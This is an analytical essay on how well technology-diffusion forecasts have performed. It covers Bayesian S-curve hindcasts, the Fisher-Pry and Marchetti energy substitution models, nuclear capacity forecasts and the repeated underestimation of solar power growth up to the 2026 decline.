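The forecasting method is Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values, called a prior, for each unknown, then gives more weight to the values that best fit the data.

1. Use the same shape, β = 2/3, for every technology, and the same assumption about how far one year's random deviation carries over into the next.
2. Set priors for the ceiling, growth rate, timing and noise by one rule for all technologies. The ceiling must be above the current level. Its most likely value before fitting is 36 times that level, but the range is wide.
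3. Draw 10,000 combinations of values, with the combinations that suit the data best appearing most often.
4. Extend each combination into the future with random noise. The median of the 10,000 paths is the point forecast, and their spread gives the intervals.

The first two steps use data pooled from other technologies. These data can't determine a new technology's ceiling, but they can suggest which values are reasonable. When the new technology's growth is still almost exponential, its own data barely narrow the range of possible ceilings, so the prior strongly influences the long-range forecast.

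### How accurate the forecasts were

For the hindcast, Wagenvoort and co-authors cut off each series at 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its eventual ceiling and forecast the rest. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough observations for a forecast at 5%. The table below gives the typical error as a factor, so 2 means the forecast was twice the actual level or half of it. Each figure averages the median errors at all later levels up to the ceiling. The last column, calculated separately, shows the error of a forecast of no change on the same measure.

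| Data end at | Bertalanffy-Richards | Logistic | Gompertz | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ceiling | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| 10% of ceiling | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 25% of ceiling | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% of ceiling | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The point forecasts made from 5% were typically off by a factor of 2.5, and around half were off by more. The chapter's abstract overstates the accuracy of the point forecasts by describing them as typically within a factor of two, even from 5%.

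Still, 2.5 is a respectable result for a forecast that may cover several decades. It is much better than assuming no change, although that is easy to beat for technologies that went on to grow twentyfold. From the halfway point, the Bertalanffy-Richards forecasts were barely better than assuming no change, and the logistic forecasts did worse. The prior is a likely cause, because it treats 36 times the current level as the most likely ceiling, while the true ceiling at this stage is only twice the current level. The Bertalanffy-Richards forecasts from the halfway point were typically about a third too high.

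The researchers compared their method only with other S-curves, so the hindcast does not show whether it would beat ARIMA, or constant growth over short horizons. They also tried the Bass model, and its forecasts were much too low. But they had not adapted the priors to that model, so they drew no strong conclusion.

From the 10% stage onwards, the Gompertz curve had the smallest typical errors. Wagenvoort discounts this because Gompertz forecasts were biased downwards, which can reduce the measured error by offsetting random overestimates. This is a good objection at the 5% stage, where Gompertz forecasts were typically 47% too low, but it is less convincing later. At 25%, the Gompertz and Bertalanffy-Richards curves had biases of about the same size in opposite directions, and at 50% the Gompertz curve had the smaller bias. The Bertalanffy-Richards curve is the better choice for young technologies,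 but these results don't show that it is the best at every stage.

Errors also depended on how far ahead the forecast was. For Bertalanffy-Richards forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling, the typical error was a factor of 1.5 by the time the technology reached 10%, 2.8 at 50% and 2.4 at the ceiling. The middle of the curve is hard to forecast because growth is fast there, and a mistake in timing can cause a large error in the level. Growth rates estimated at the 5% stage were about a quarter lower than those from the full records, so the forecasts placed the steep part of the curve too late. Wagenvoort calculates that ordinary fluctuations would cause an error of about 28% at the 5% stage even if the forecaster knew the true curve.

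### Calibration and the extra widening

To check calibration, the researchers noted where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, 10% of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, half fall below the median, and so on. They measured miscalibration as the largest gap between these percentages and the actual ones. The gap was 30 percentage points for forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling, about 22 points at 10% and 25%, and 17 points at 50%. The main problem was that too many outcomes fell near or above the top of the forecast range.

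The researchers therefore widened the intervals after fitting, without moving the median. If m is the median forecast and y is one of the simulated values, the adjusted value is:

m·(y/m)^w when y is above m

m·(y/m)^√w when y is below m

A w above 1 widens the interval on both sides, and more on the upper side. The best values of w were 1.93 for forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, 2.72 at 10%, 3.58 at 25% and 1.73 at 50%. If the median is 100 and the original interval runs from 50 to 200, the new interval runs from about 38 to 380 with w = 1.93, and from about 27 to 1,200 with w = 3.58. A real forecaster does not know the technology's stage, so the method estimates it from the fitted ceiling and sets w accordingly.

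Widening reduced the largest calibration gap to between 10 and 14 percentage points. The researchers then left out each technology in turn, recalculated w from the others and applied it to the one left out. The gaps changed by no more than half a point, so no single technology was responsible for the improvement. The values of w were also fairly similar when the researchers restored nearly all the series they had removed by judgement, bringing the total to 154 technologies.

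When they simulated data that followed their model exactly, forecasts at the 5% stage needed almost no widening, with w at about 1.1. The adjustment for real technologies therefore mostly corrects for ways the model is wrong. The correction is legitimate, but it comes from the same collection of technologies as the model. The researchers also had the full records available when they chose β and tested their priors, so even the technologies they left out were not completely new to the method.

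### Will the next technology resemble the pool?

Pooling should help because one technology's early data contain little information about its future, while many completed histories show what usually happens next. The hindcasts support this. The typical error rose when Wagenvoort and co-authors replaced their usual prior with a much vaguer one. Using different priors for different stages of diffusion substantially reduced the errors from the 5% stage, and calibration remained good.

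That last test gave the forecaster some help, because the researchers chose each prior based on where they had cut off the data. They argue that an analyst can judge the stage from the shape of the curve. This is reasonable once growth has visibly slowed, but at 5% of the ceiling the slowdown is usually too small to see.

Other kinds of pooling have also worked. Glavackij and colleagues trained a neural network on many research fields at once and tested it on others. Using only the first third of the record, it had a mean error of 43%, compared with 60% for ARIMA. MacRae found that a simple average of the 25 declining series, rescaled to a common size and duration, forecast about as well as the two best fitted curves.

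Pooling can even produce a forecast before a product has any sales. *DIRECTV* describes a five-year forecast for satellite television, made in 1992 with the Bass model. The team based the model's parameters partly on surveys of what people intended to buy and partly on guesses by analogy. It later judged the forecast "quite good" against actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. This evidence is valuable because the forecast was made before the sales it predicted, but it is one case, assessed by the team that made the forecast.

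The main objection is that the 120 technologies in the database may not resemble the next one. Every series in it grew and then levelled off, so it omits technologies that never took off. A forecaster who uses it therefore assumes that the new technology will succeed, which makes the forecasts too optimistic for a new technology chosen at random. The researchers also removed successful technologies that showed no signs of levelling off, such as lithium-ion batteries and German offshore wind. This could make the forecasts too pessimistic about the biggest successes.

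The newer technologies in the database generally spread faster than the older ones, but slow recent ones are missing because a recent technology could enter the database only if it had already completed most of its growth. The trend therefore may not mean that the next technology will spread faster still.

A forecaster could use a smaller pool of more similar technologies, but would then have fewer histories to learn from. Only 10 of the 120 technologies are in information and communications, too few to show how often something unusual happens. Wagenvoort leaves grouping by sector to future work.

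The researchers also tested the method on deliberately difficult energy cases before forecasting solar and wind power. Gas and hydropower output rose above even the widened intervals because total energy demand kept growing after their shares had levelled off. For nuclear power, a forecast from 1974 gives a median of about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy in 2024, more than four times the actual figure of about 2,500. The actual figure was still within the widened 95% interval, near the bottom, which counts as a success for calibration, but the forecast would have been little help to anyone deciding in 1974 how many reactors to build.

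## Substitution: forecasts that one energy source would replace another

When a new technology does the same job as an old one, a forecaster can assume it will take the whole market instead of estimating its saturation level. Fisher and Pry (1971) built a model on this assumption in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. Energy forecasters soon adopted the model, and their predictions for 2000 and after can now be checked.

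### The Fisher-Pry model

Let f be the new technology's share of the market, which leaves 1 − f for the old one. In the Fisher-Pry model, f follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, so the logarithm of the odds is a straight line in time:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − t0)

With the ceiling fixed, two observations of the market share are enough to find k and t0.

Suppose a technology has 5% of the market one year and 10% five years later. Its odds have risen from 1/19 to 1/9, a factor of 2.11, so k is ln(2.11)/5, or about 0.15 per year. At that rate, its share will reach 50% about 15 years after the second observation and 90% about 29 years after it. But if the true ceiling is 40%, the same two observations imply shares of 32% and 39% on those dates. Assuming a 100% ceiling produces a definite forecast from very little data, but the assumption determines much of the long-range result.

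Fisher and Pry found that the model fitted a wide variety of past substitutions very well, including changes in how manufacturers made steel, turpentine and paint. They claimed that once a new technology had taken a few percent of a market, it would go on to take the rest, except where part of the market was "locked" against it. Their examples were substitutions that had taken hold, so they could not show how often a technology gains a few percent and then stops.

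### Several energy sources at once

In the 1970s the physicist Cesare Marchetti applied the model to energy at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a think tank in Austria. Wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power were all competing at once, and they couldn't all follow logistic curves to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, dealt with this as follows:

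1. Fit a logistic curve to each source's share during its growth or decline.
2. Find the oldest source that is still gaining share. Let every other source follow its own curve, and give this one whatever remains of the market. As newer sources expand, its share slows, peaks and starts to fall.
3. When the log odds of its share are falling in nearly a straight line, put it on a logistic decline. The next-oldest source then gets the remainder.

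Under these rules no source has to reach 100%, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that shares usually peaked at 60 to 70%. But each new source's share still grows toward 100% until competition from a later source stops it, and the model cannot predict when a later source will appear. A source in decline can never recover, because the model fixes its rate of decline.

The curves closely fitted world data from 1860 to 1974. A new source took about a century to go from 1% to 50% of the market, which implies a k of about 0.046 per year and a takeover time of about 96 years. Wars and depressions seemed to make no lasting difference. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". They doubted that scarcity drove the changes, since oil had taken market share from coal while coal was still plentiful. They also doubted that the 1973 oil price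 rises would alter the pace.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic tested the model by fitting its curves to data from 1900 to 1920 and comparing them with the next fifty years. The curves closely matched the data for most sources, but the estimate for natural gas was off by about 7 percentage points at the end, a large error for a fuel with about a fifth of the market. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the two researchers had seen the later data when they devised the model's rules.

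They called their projections exploratory and said they were mainly interested in the past. Even so, *Toward a New Energy History* (Gross and Needham, 2026) reports that similar graphs informed energy policy across the industrialized world in the 1970s.

### Forecast and actual shares

Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected coal to be phased out fairly quickly, natural gas to dominate over the next fifty years, and solar power and fusion to play a negligible role in that period. For nuclear power, they chose a share of 6% of world energy in 2000, with 10% as an alternative. The curves for West Germany showed oil virtually disappearing as an energy source by 2000, and they wondered what cars would run on.

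The table compares these forecasts with later shares of the world's commercial energy, which excludes traditional fuels such as firewood. The coal, oil and gas figures up to 2008 come from Vaclav Smil's chapter *The Pace of Energy Transitions*. So does the forecast, made in the early 1980s, that gas would supply half of world energy by 2000. The 2022 figures are two-year projections from actual data and come from *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024).

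| Source | Early 1970s | Forecast | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 27% | Fairly rapid phase-out | Just under 24% in 2000, 29% in 2008, about 27% in 2022 |
| Oil | 48% | Decline, with gas overtaking it | Just under 37% in 2008, about 30% in 2022 |
| Natural gas | 20% | Dominance, with half the market by 2000 | 24% in 2008, about 25% in 2022 |
| Nuclear | 1% | 6% or 10% in 2000, then further growth | About 4% in 2022 |

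The forecast was right about the direction of oil's share but badly wrong about coal and gas. Coal lost share until 2000, as predicted, but then recovered, largely because of growth in China and India. Gas gained only a few percentage points in half a century. Wagenvoort finds that fossil fuels as a whole have supplied about 80% of useful energy (energy after conversion losses) for the past thirty years.

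Smil, a historian of energy and a prominent critic of long-range energy forecasts, argued in 2000 that Marchetti was wrong to think nobody could influence the energy system, and that many forces began to reshape it after 1973. He also disputes that new sources replace old ones. In *Energy at the Crossroads* (2006), he points out that the use of wood and other plant fuels roughly doubled during the twentieth century, and that they still provided about 10% of the world's energy. Gross and Needham agree that new energy sources almost never wholly replace old ones.

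Smil and Marchetti agree that energy transitions take decades. Their dispute is over whether the slow changes are regular enough to forecast, and the record since 1973 supports Smil. (Smil's own scepticism about new energy sources extended to solar power, which has since grown very fast.)

Supporters of the model replied that the deviations were temporary and the old trends would soon return. According to Modis, work from IIASA still used the model unchanged as late as 2002. Even Modis now calls the original picture "unquestionably no longer valid" and traces the first deviations to the mid-1960s. If that date is right, the curves began to fail before Marchetti drew them and before the 1973 oil crisis, so the crisis cannot be the whole explanation.

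Modis tried to make the method work by combining energy sources into groups whose shares did follow straight lines. Using data to 2017, Modis grouped coal with oil, and natural gas with hydropower, and forecast that renewables other than hydropower would supply 5.4% of the world's energy in 2050. Using data to 2020, Modis kept coal and oil together but separated gas from hydropower. The forecast for renewables in 2050 rose to 28%, and the forecast for coal and oil fell from 56% to 30%. Revisions to the underlying statistics explain some of the difference, but a forecast that changes fivefold with three more years of data and a new grouping is of little use for planning. The straight lines are also weak evidence for the method, because Modis chose the groups that produced them.

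### Nuclear power

Official forecasts for nuclear power were far more ambitious than those of Marchetti and Nakicenovic. In 1975, when the world had about 92 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity, Goodman and Krymm reported two of them in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) most likely figure for 2000 was 3,600 GW, and its maximum was 5,300 GW. The US Atomic Energy Commission expected between 2,450 and 3,950 GW worldwide, including 850 to 1,400 GW in the United States.

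World nuclear capacity was 370 GW at the end of 2006, according to *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007), about a tenth of what the IAEA had thought likely for 2000. It had hardly grown by the end of 2024, when it was 377 GW, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*. For the United States, Smil compares a 1974 forecast of 1,200 GW in 2000 with an actual figure of 81.5 GW, less than 7% of the forecast.

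None of these forecasts came from a fitted S-curve. The IAEA's figures combined estimates by national experts, market surveys in developing countries and communist governments' plans. The economic case for nuclear power looked overwhelming after the price of oil quadrupled. Goodman and Krymm put the cost of nuclear fuel at no more than 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, compared with 1.6 cents for fuel oil. They reasoned that, on cost alone, nearly all new power stations meant to run around the clock should be nuclear from 1980 on.

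They also warned about licensing delays, public opposition and the difficulty of financing expensive plants at high interest rates, and they noted that the oil shock had made demand for electricity hard to predict. Their main forecast still had nuclear power providing close to 40% of the world's electrical capacity by 2000.

Accidents are the best-known explanation for the stall. Wagenvoort shows that nuclear output grew by about 30% a year during its rapid expansion and more slowly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Growth then fell from about 15% to about 5% a year after Chernobyl in 1986, and output shrank for a time after Fukushima in 2011. Public opinion also turned against nuclear power after these accidents.

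Forecasts of US nuclear capacity had already fallen five years before the Three Mile Island accident. The capacity expected for 1980 rose from 40 GW in forecasts made in 1962 to about 150 GW in those made in 1970, then fell to 102 GW by 1974. Goodman and Krymm attributed the delays and changing cost estimates to construction problems, repeated design changes, shortages of components, regulation and finance.

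Demand was also weaker than expected. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes how forecasters extrapolated US energy use from the late 1960s and early 1970s, when oil was cheap, and so greatly overestimated future use. The only forecast that came close was designed to show that a future powered by renewables was possible. Because demand grew less, utilities needed fewer new power stations of any kind. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, since a slow, expensive project is also easier for opponents to stop.

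Later official projections were much lower, though perhaps still too high. In 2007 the IAEA's low projection for 2030 was 447 GW, which counted only existing plants and those under construction or firmly planned. Reactors under construction at the end of 2024 totaled 64 GW. Even if all of them start by 2030 and no existing reactor closes, total capacity will be slightly below 447 GW unless some idle reactors restart. According to World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, the IAEA's latest projections for 2040 range from 535 to 692 GW.

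Marchetti and Nakicenovic's forecast for 2000 was much closer. They considered nuclear power its weakest part, because nuclear's share was still too small to show how fast it would grow, and they chose a figure below what official construction plans implied. Nuclear power levelled off around 1995 at about 4.5% of useful energy. This is roughly 6% on their measure, which gives nuclear power a larger share because it counts the heat reactors produce.

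Their forecast for 2000 was about right, but they expected the growth to continue. A Fisher-Pry line through their figures of 2% for 1977 and 6% for 2000 reaches about 17% in 2024, roughly four times the actual share. Nuclear power is also a counterexample to the claim that a substitution runs to completion after the first few percent. Its share of the world's electricity passed 10% in 1983, but the IAEA put it at only 14% in 2008.

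### What a fitted curve would have predicted

Wagenvoort's hindcast from 1974 was far too high, but less so than the official forecasts. If reactors ran at 70% of capacity, as Goodman and Krymm assumed, the 3,600 GW forecast for 2000 would produce about 22,000 terawatt-hours a year, twice Wagenvoort's median for 2024. The comparison somewhat favours Wagenvoort, because the method was designed with decades of later evidence about how technologies spread.

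The 1974 hindcast allowed for a wide range of ceilings, so its 95% interval included the stall, whereas a Fisher-Pry forecast gives a stall no probability. Wagenvoort argues that no model based only on past growth could have predicted the accidents and the regulation that followed, and that such a model can at best give an outcome like this some probability.

A second hindcast started in 1984, when the slowdown was visible in the data but Chernobyl and Fukushima had not yet happened. It still followed the later trend reasonably well.

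Wagenvoort says such disruptions are rare among the technologies in the database, but acknowledges that this is partly because of how the technologies were selected.

### Shares of a growing market

A correct forecast of an energy source's share does not show how much of it people will use. In 2008 coal's share of world energy was about the same as in 1973, but the world was getting twice as much energy from it. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year over the past century, which doubles it every 35 years. At that rate, a source whose share halves over 35 years still supplies as much energy as before.

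Wagenvoort tested three ways of handling this in thirty-year hindcasts for gas and hydropower. The first forecast the share, the second forecast output with a fixed ceiling, and the third forecast output with a ceiling that rises by 2% a year:

L(t) = L·exp(0.02t)

Forecasts of the share were reasonable, though a little overconfident. Forecasts of output were too low with the fixed ceiling, as already described, but the median forecasts were close to the actual output with the rising ceiling.

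This was partly because gas and hydropower happened to grow at about the same rate as the market. Oil use, by contrast, grew by only about 1.3% a year over the four decades to 2022, and nuclear output has fallen slightly from its peak. It was also because Wagenvoort took the 2% from a record that included the test years. A forecaster in the 1970s would have had to choose the growth rate without hindsight, when electricity use in industrial countries had been growing by 7 to 8% a year and most experts expected that to continue.

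## Solar power: official outlooks and fitted curves that were both too low

Solar power is the standard example of a technology that outgrew its forecasts. Critics have mostly focused on the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy and publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the solar projections in successive editions against what the world installed. By 2017 the chart was so well known that Business Insider covered it in *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*. In the chart, installations rise more and more steeply, while each projection starts from the latest figure and then stays almost level.

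The chart shows annual additions, meaning the capacity installed in each year, so a level line still means that total capacity is growing.

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher and colleague of Hoekstra's, looked more closely at the 2017 and 2018 editions in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. (PV is short for photovoltaic, the ordinary kind of solar panel.) Their main scenario kept additions at around 100 GW a year for two decades. The industry association SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW of additions in 2025, up 12% on 2024, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* (2026). Its growth figures imply about 590 GW in 2024 and 450 GW in 2023. The world therefore added about as much solar power in those three years as the IEA's scenario would have added in seventeen.

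### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA's usual answer is that the *Outlook* contains scenarios, not forecasts. This is a good defence of the Current Policies Scenario, in which support for solar power ended whenever the existing laws expired. It is weaker for the New Policies Scenario, the main one in Hoekstra's chart, which assumed that governments would renew their policies. In its successor, the Stated Policies Scenario, the IEA goes further by judging how serious each government target is and whether the government will follow through, as Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* explains. These judgements make the scenario close to a forecast.

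Koomey also found the level lines hard to explain under the IEA's own assumptions. In the 2017 edition, renewing policies nearly doubled the annual additions in 2040, and the more ambitious Sustainable Development Scenario doubled them again. Policy therefore seemed to be the main driver of solar power in the model. But if policy had caused a decade of rapid growth, keeping the same policies should have produced at least some further growth. Solar panels also get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, so even 100 GW a year would have lowered their cost and attracted more buyers.

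Koomey suspected that the model contained a built-in limit on the share of wind and solar power. The suspicion was reasonable because Koomey and colleagues had earlier found three such limits in a US government energy model, which held back wind power even under a high carbon tax.

The IEA's annual report on renewables is a better test of the agency, because the IEA itself calls the results a "medium-term forecast", for example in *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*. These forecasts were also too low. In May 2021, the IEA raised its six-month-old forecasts of wind and solar additions by over 25% for 2021 and by 30% for 2022 (Carbon Brief, *Exceptional new normal*, 2021). The 2022 edition raised the forecast for all renewables by a further 28%, to 76% above the 2020 edition's forecast (Carbon Brief, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after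 ‘largest ever’ revision*).

The IEA attributed the 2022 revision to the energy crisis and the policies that governments adopted in response. Forecasters in 2020 could not have been expected to foresee those. However, unexpected policies can also slow a technology down, so over many years the errors should have gone in both directions, but the forecasts for solar power were nearly always too low.

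Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) looks back at forecasts from 2019. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual additions to top out at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The research firm BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 GW in 2021, but by early that year had raised the range to 160 to 209 GW. BloombergNEF acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been close to the outcome or well below it.

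The table lists these forecasts alongside some more recent ones. The 2022 outcome is a rough estimate based on total capacity and later additions.

| Published | Forecaster | Annual additions expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 and 2018 | IEA, New Policies Scenario | About 100 GW for two decades | About 590 GW in 2024, 664 GW in 2025 |
| 2019 | Wood Mackenzie | At most 120–125 GW through 2024 | About 590 GW in 2024 |
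| 2019 | BloombergNEF | 124–157 GW in 2021 | Forecast raised to 160–209 GW |
| May 2021 | IEA, medium-term forecast | 162 GW in 2022 | Roughly 200 GW |
| October 2025 | IEA, medium-term forecast | Nearly 600 GW in 2025 | 634 GW by the IEA's count |
| December 2025 | BloombergNEF | 649 GW in 2026 | Forecast cut to 556 GW |

The IEA's forecasts for the next year or two missed by far less than its long-range scenarios. Part of the long-range error is excusable because a scenario is not a forecast, but the agency's explicit forecasts were also too low.

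### A ceiling below 400 GW

None of these figures came from a fitted S-curve, but Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes fitted S-curves to world solar and wind capacity in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (2017). Their data ran to the end of 2015, when capacity was 229 GW for solar and 433 GW for wind.

Their logistic curve for solar power had a ceiling of between 314 and 397 GW (a 95% confidence interval) and an inflection point in 2013 or 2014, which implied that solar power was already more than halfway to its ceiling in 2015. Ten years later, world capacity was about 2,900 GW, according to de l’Epine (2026), who works on market statistics for an IEA research programme on solar power. That was about seven times the top of the interval, and it meant that capacity in 2015 had been only 8% of the level reached a decade later.

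Hansen and colleagues also tried a more optimistic version, in which they added the solar industry's own forecasts for 2016 to 2020 to the data. Although these forecasts were rather cautious, adding them doubled the ceiling, to between 665 and 851 GW, and moved the inflection point four years later, to 2017 or 2018.

They predicted that combined wind and solar capacity would level off at about 1,600 GW around 2030, or 1,800 GW in the most optimistic case, and called this an early warning that the world would miss its climate targets. Solar capacity alone is now far above both figures.

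Hansen and colleagues had some grounds for confidence, because they had repeated the exercise for nuclear power and European hydropower using only data from before 1985, and the estimated ceilings were within 20% of the true ones. But the inflection points of their curves were in 1982 or 1983 for nuclear power and in the late 1960s for hydropower. By 1985, both technologies were therefore near or past the middle of their growth, where a fitted ceiling starts to be informative. The test could not show whether solar power had reached that stage.

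Hansen and colleagues also had weaker evidence of a slowdown for solar power than for wind. Solar power's growth rate had no downward trend over the whole period, only a drop after 2010. Much of that drop came from Europe, which had three quarters of the world's solar capacity in 2010 and then slowed sharply. Between 2010 and 2015, capacity tripled in Europe and grew about fourteenfold elsewhere. They fitted a separate curve to Europe and got a ceiling of about 100 GW of total capacity, but the European Union installed 67 GW in 2025 alone.

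### Could the data show a ceiling at all?

The physicist Kristoffer Rypdal objected at the time that the data could not support a ceiling. *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector* (Rypdal, 2018) used annual solar electricity generation up to 2016 and fitted the curves differently.

Hansen and colleagues had fitted their curves to the raw levels. When a quantity grows a thousandfold, the last few observations are so large that they almost entirely determine such a fit, and an ordinary fluctuation in those years can look like a permanent slowdown. Rypdal fitted the logarithm of the curve to the logarithm of the data, which gives the early years equal weight. This fit kept improving as the ceiling rose, and exponential growth, which has no ceiling, fitted best. The squared error was 0.161 with a ceiling of 550 terawatt-hours (TWh), 0.123 with 10,000 TWh and 0.121 with a million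 TWh. The world uses less than 30,000 TWh of electricity a year, so an absurd ceiling fitted the data about as well as a plausible one.

For wind power, the same method did find a best-fitting ceiling, less than 50% above the level at the time. Rypdal thought this unrealistically low and questioned the evidence for it. Deviations from the trend lasted about four years, so two decades of annual data contained only about five independent observations, too few to establish that growth was slowing. Rypdal also simulated a hundred random paths of exponential growth, and the actual record for wind power looked like one of them.

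Hansen and Aksnes (2017), in *Interactive comment on Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector*, replied to an earlier version of this paper. They said the 2016 figures strengthened the evidence of a slowdown, and they rejected a suggestion that such results should stay unpublished because opponents of renewable energy might misuse them. But they largely conceded the main point, agreeing that the uncertainties were huge and that only future data would settle the question.

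Those data now exist. The table shows what several simple methods would have predicted for the end of 2025 from the capacity figures up to 2015 in the appendix of Hansen and colleagues' article.

| Method | Capacity at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve (Hansen and colleagues) | 314–397 GW |
| Logistic curve with industry forecasts added | 665–851 GW |
| Additions stay at the 2015 level of 51 GW a year | About 740 GW |
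| Growth continues at 2015's rate of 29% a year | About 2,840 GW |
| Growth continues at the rate of a fitted exponential curve | 4,600–7,600 GW |
| Actual | About 2,900 GW |

The best forecast came from the crude assumption that capacity would keep growing at its latest percentage rate. It was within about 2% after ten years, but this was partly luck. Applied two years earlier, when capacity had just grown by 38%, the same rule gives about 6,700 GW for 2025, which is 2.3 times too high. The logistic curve was further off, at least seven times too low. Holding additions level, as the IEA habitually did, would also have beaten the logistic curve, despite being wrong by a factor of four.

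Rypdal also proposed an alternative to both curves, in which growth slows down but never stops:

y(t) = p·(t + t0)^q

Here t is the time since 2008, t0 is a positive constant that sets where the curve starts (not an inflection point), and p sets the scale. The proportional growth rate is q/(t + t0), so it falls steadily towards zero without imposing a ceiling. For solar power Rypdal estimated q at about 2.7, which implies growth of less than 18% in 2025. Solar generation actually grew 27% that year, rising by about 600 TWh to 2,800 TWh, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Solar power has grown more slowly than Rypdal's exponential curve and faster than the curve proposed to replace it. Rypdal was right about what could not be inferred from the data, but it was no easier to choose a better curve from the same data.

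### How the choice of years changes the answer

A forecast ceiling can also depend heavily on which years the forecaster uses. Plotting the growth rates since the end of 2010 against capacity, using the figures in Hansen and colleagues' appendix, and extending a straight line to zero growth gives a ceiling of about 310 GW, close to the bottom of their interval. Leaving out 2011, the peak of the European boom, raises it to about 450 GW. The last two years alone give no ceiling, because the growth rate did not fall between 2014 and 2015.

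*The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) traces unreliable conclusions about energy technologies to selective use of data, ad hoc assumptions and overfitting, and examines a more recent model of wind and solar growth in detail. Baumgärtner's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (2025), includes this work and concludes that many published limits to wind and solar growth are not robust. As of August 2025, Baumgärtner found no significant departure from exponential growth in either technology, and no reliable sign of when one would come.

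Baumgärtner expects exponential growth to end at some point, perhaps because of shortages of materials or land, or because of public opposition. The finding is only that the record up to then did not show when this would happen.

### Forecasts that are still open

Way and colleagues (2022) started from solar power's long record of rapid growth instead of estimating when it would end. They forecast the costs of clean energy technologies and combined those forecasts with scenarios for how fast each technology spreads. In the fastest scenario, solar power keeps growing at about its historical rate for roughly a decade before slowing down. The costs are forecast with probabilities, but the growth rates are assumed, so fast growth since 2022 does not by itself show that their method works.

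Baumgärtner cites Way and colleagues in support of a calculation that, if past trends continue, solar power could generate 16.7 petawatt-hours (PWh; 1 PWh is 1,000 TWh) a year by 2035, enough to replace all electricity from fossil fuels. Reaching that from 2.8 PWh in 2025 would take growth of about 20% a year. This is well below the 30% of recent decades, but annual additions would still have to grow several times over.

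After hindcasting mature technologies, Wagenvoort used the same method to forecast solar power. The median forecast for 2050 is about 80 PWh a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 470 PWh. Reaching the median would require average growth of about 14% a year from 2025, compared with about 6% for the bottom of the interval and about 23% for the top.

The top of this interval is 36 times its bottom, so it is not much use for planning a power grid. But it reflects what we can infer from past growth better than a ceiling of 314 to 397 GW does. It still puts the chance that solar power will produce less than half as much electricity in 2050 as the world used from all sources in 2023 at only 5%.

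The top of the interval is less believable. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that the world will use energy at a rate of about 30 terawatts in 2050, or about 260 PWh over the year. Solar power cannot supply 470 PWh unless demand grows far beyond that. The forecast extrapolates from how technologies have grown and does not account for future energy demand, so a forecaster could reasonably use demand to lower the upper end.

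### The fall in 2026

After two decades of being too low, solar forecasts have now turned out too high. In December 2025, BloombergNEF expected 649 GW of additions in 2026. By 30 November 2026, it had cut this to 556 GW, 15% below the 655 GW it counted for 2025, according to *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (Joule Post, 2026). *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW, down 14% from 634 GW. In mid-2026, SolarPower Europe still expected 612 GW.

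Each forecast has to be compared with the same organization's count for the previous year, because the counts differ. Figures for 2025 range from the IEA's first estimate of 605 GW to SolarPower Europe's 664 GW, partly because some statistics give the panels' direct-current rating and others the plant's alternating-current capacity, which is usually lower. SolarPower Europe calls the fall the first in more than twenty years, while the research firm GlobalData calls it the first since 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026).

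Some forecasters predicted the fall. In October 2025 the IEA predicted that additions would dip slightly between 2026 and 2028 (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). S&P Global predicted a steep drop in China and the first worldwide decline in more than a decade (Kumar, *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026*, 2025). The IEA deserves only some credit, because it had repeatedly predicted a plateau and was bound to be right eventually.

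Forecasts for 2030 have fallen too. The IEA has lowered its forecast for additions in that year from nearly 700 GW to 632 GW, and BloombergNEF now expects 658 GW. Each figure is almost the same as the forecaster's own count for 2025, so both forecasts would be level lines on Hoekstra's chart, like the IEA's earlier ones. This time BloombergNEF also expects additions to stay level, but SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW.

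The simplest explanation for the fall is a change of policy in China, which installed more than half of the world's new solar power in 2025. In June 2025, China stopped paying fixed prices for new wind and solar power and made developers compete in auctions. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* describes how developers rushed to finish projects before the deadline. China then added 111 GW in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 240 GW in the same period of 2025, according to official figures reported in *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026).

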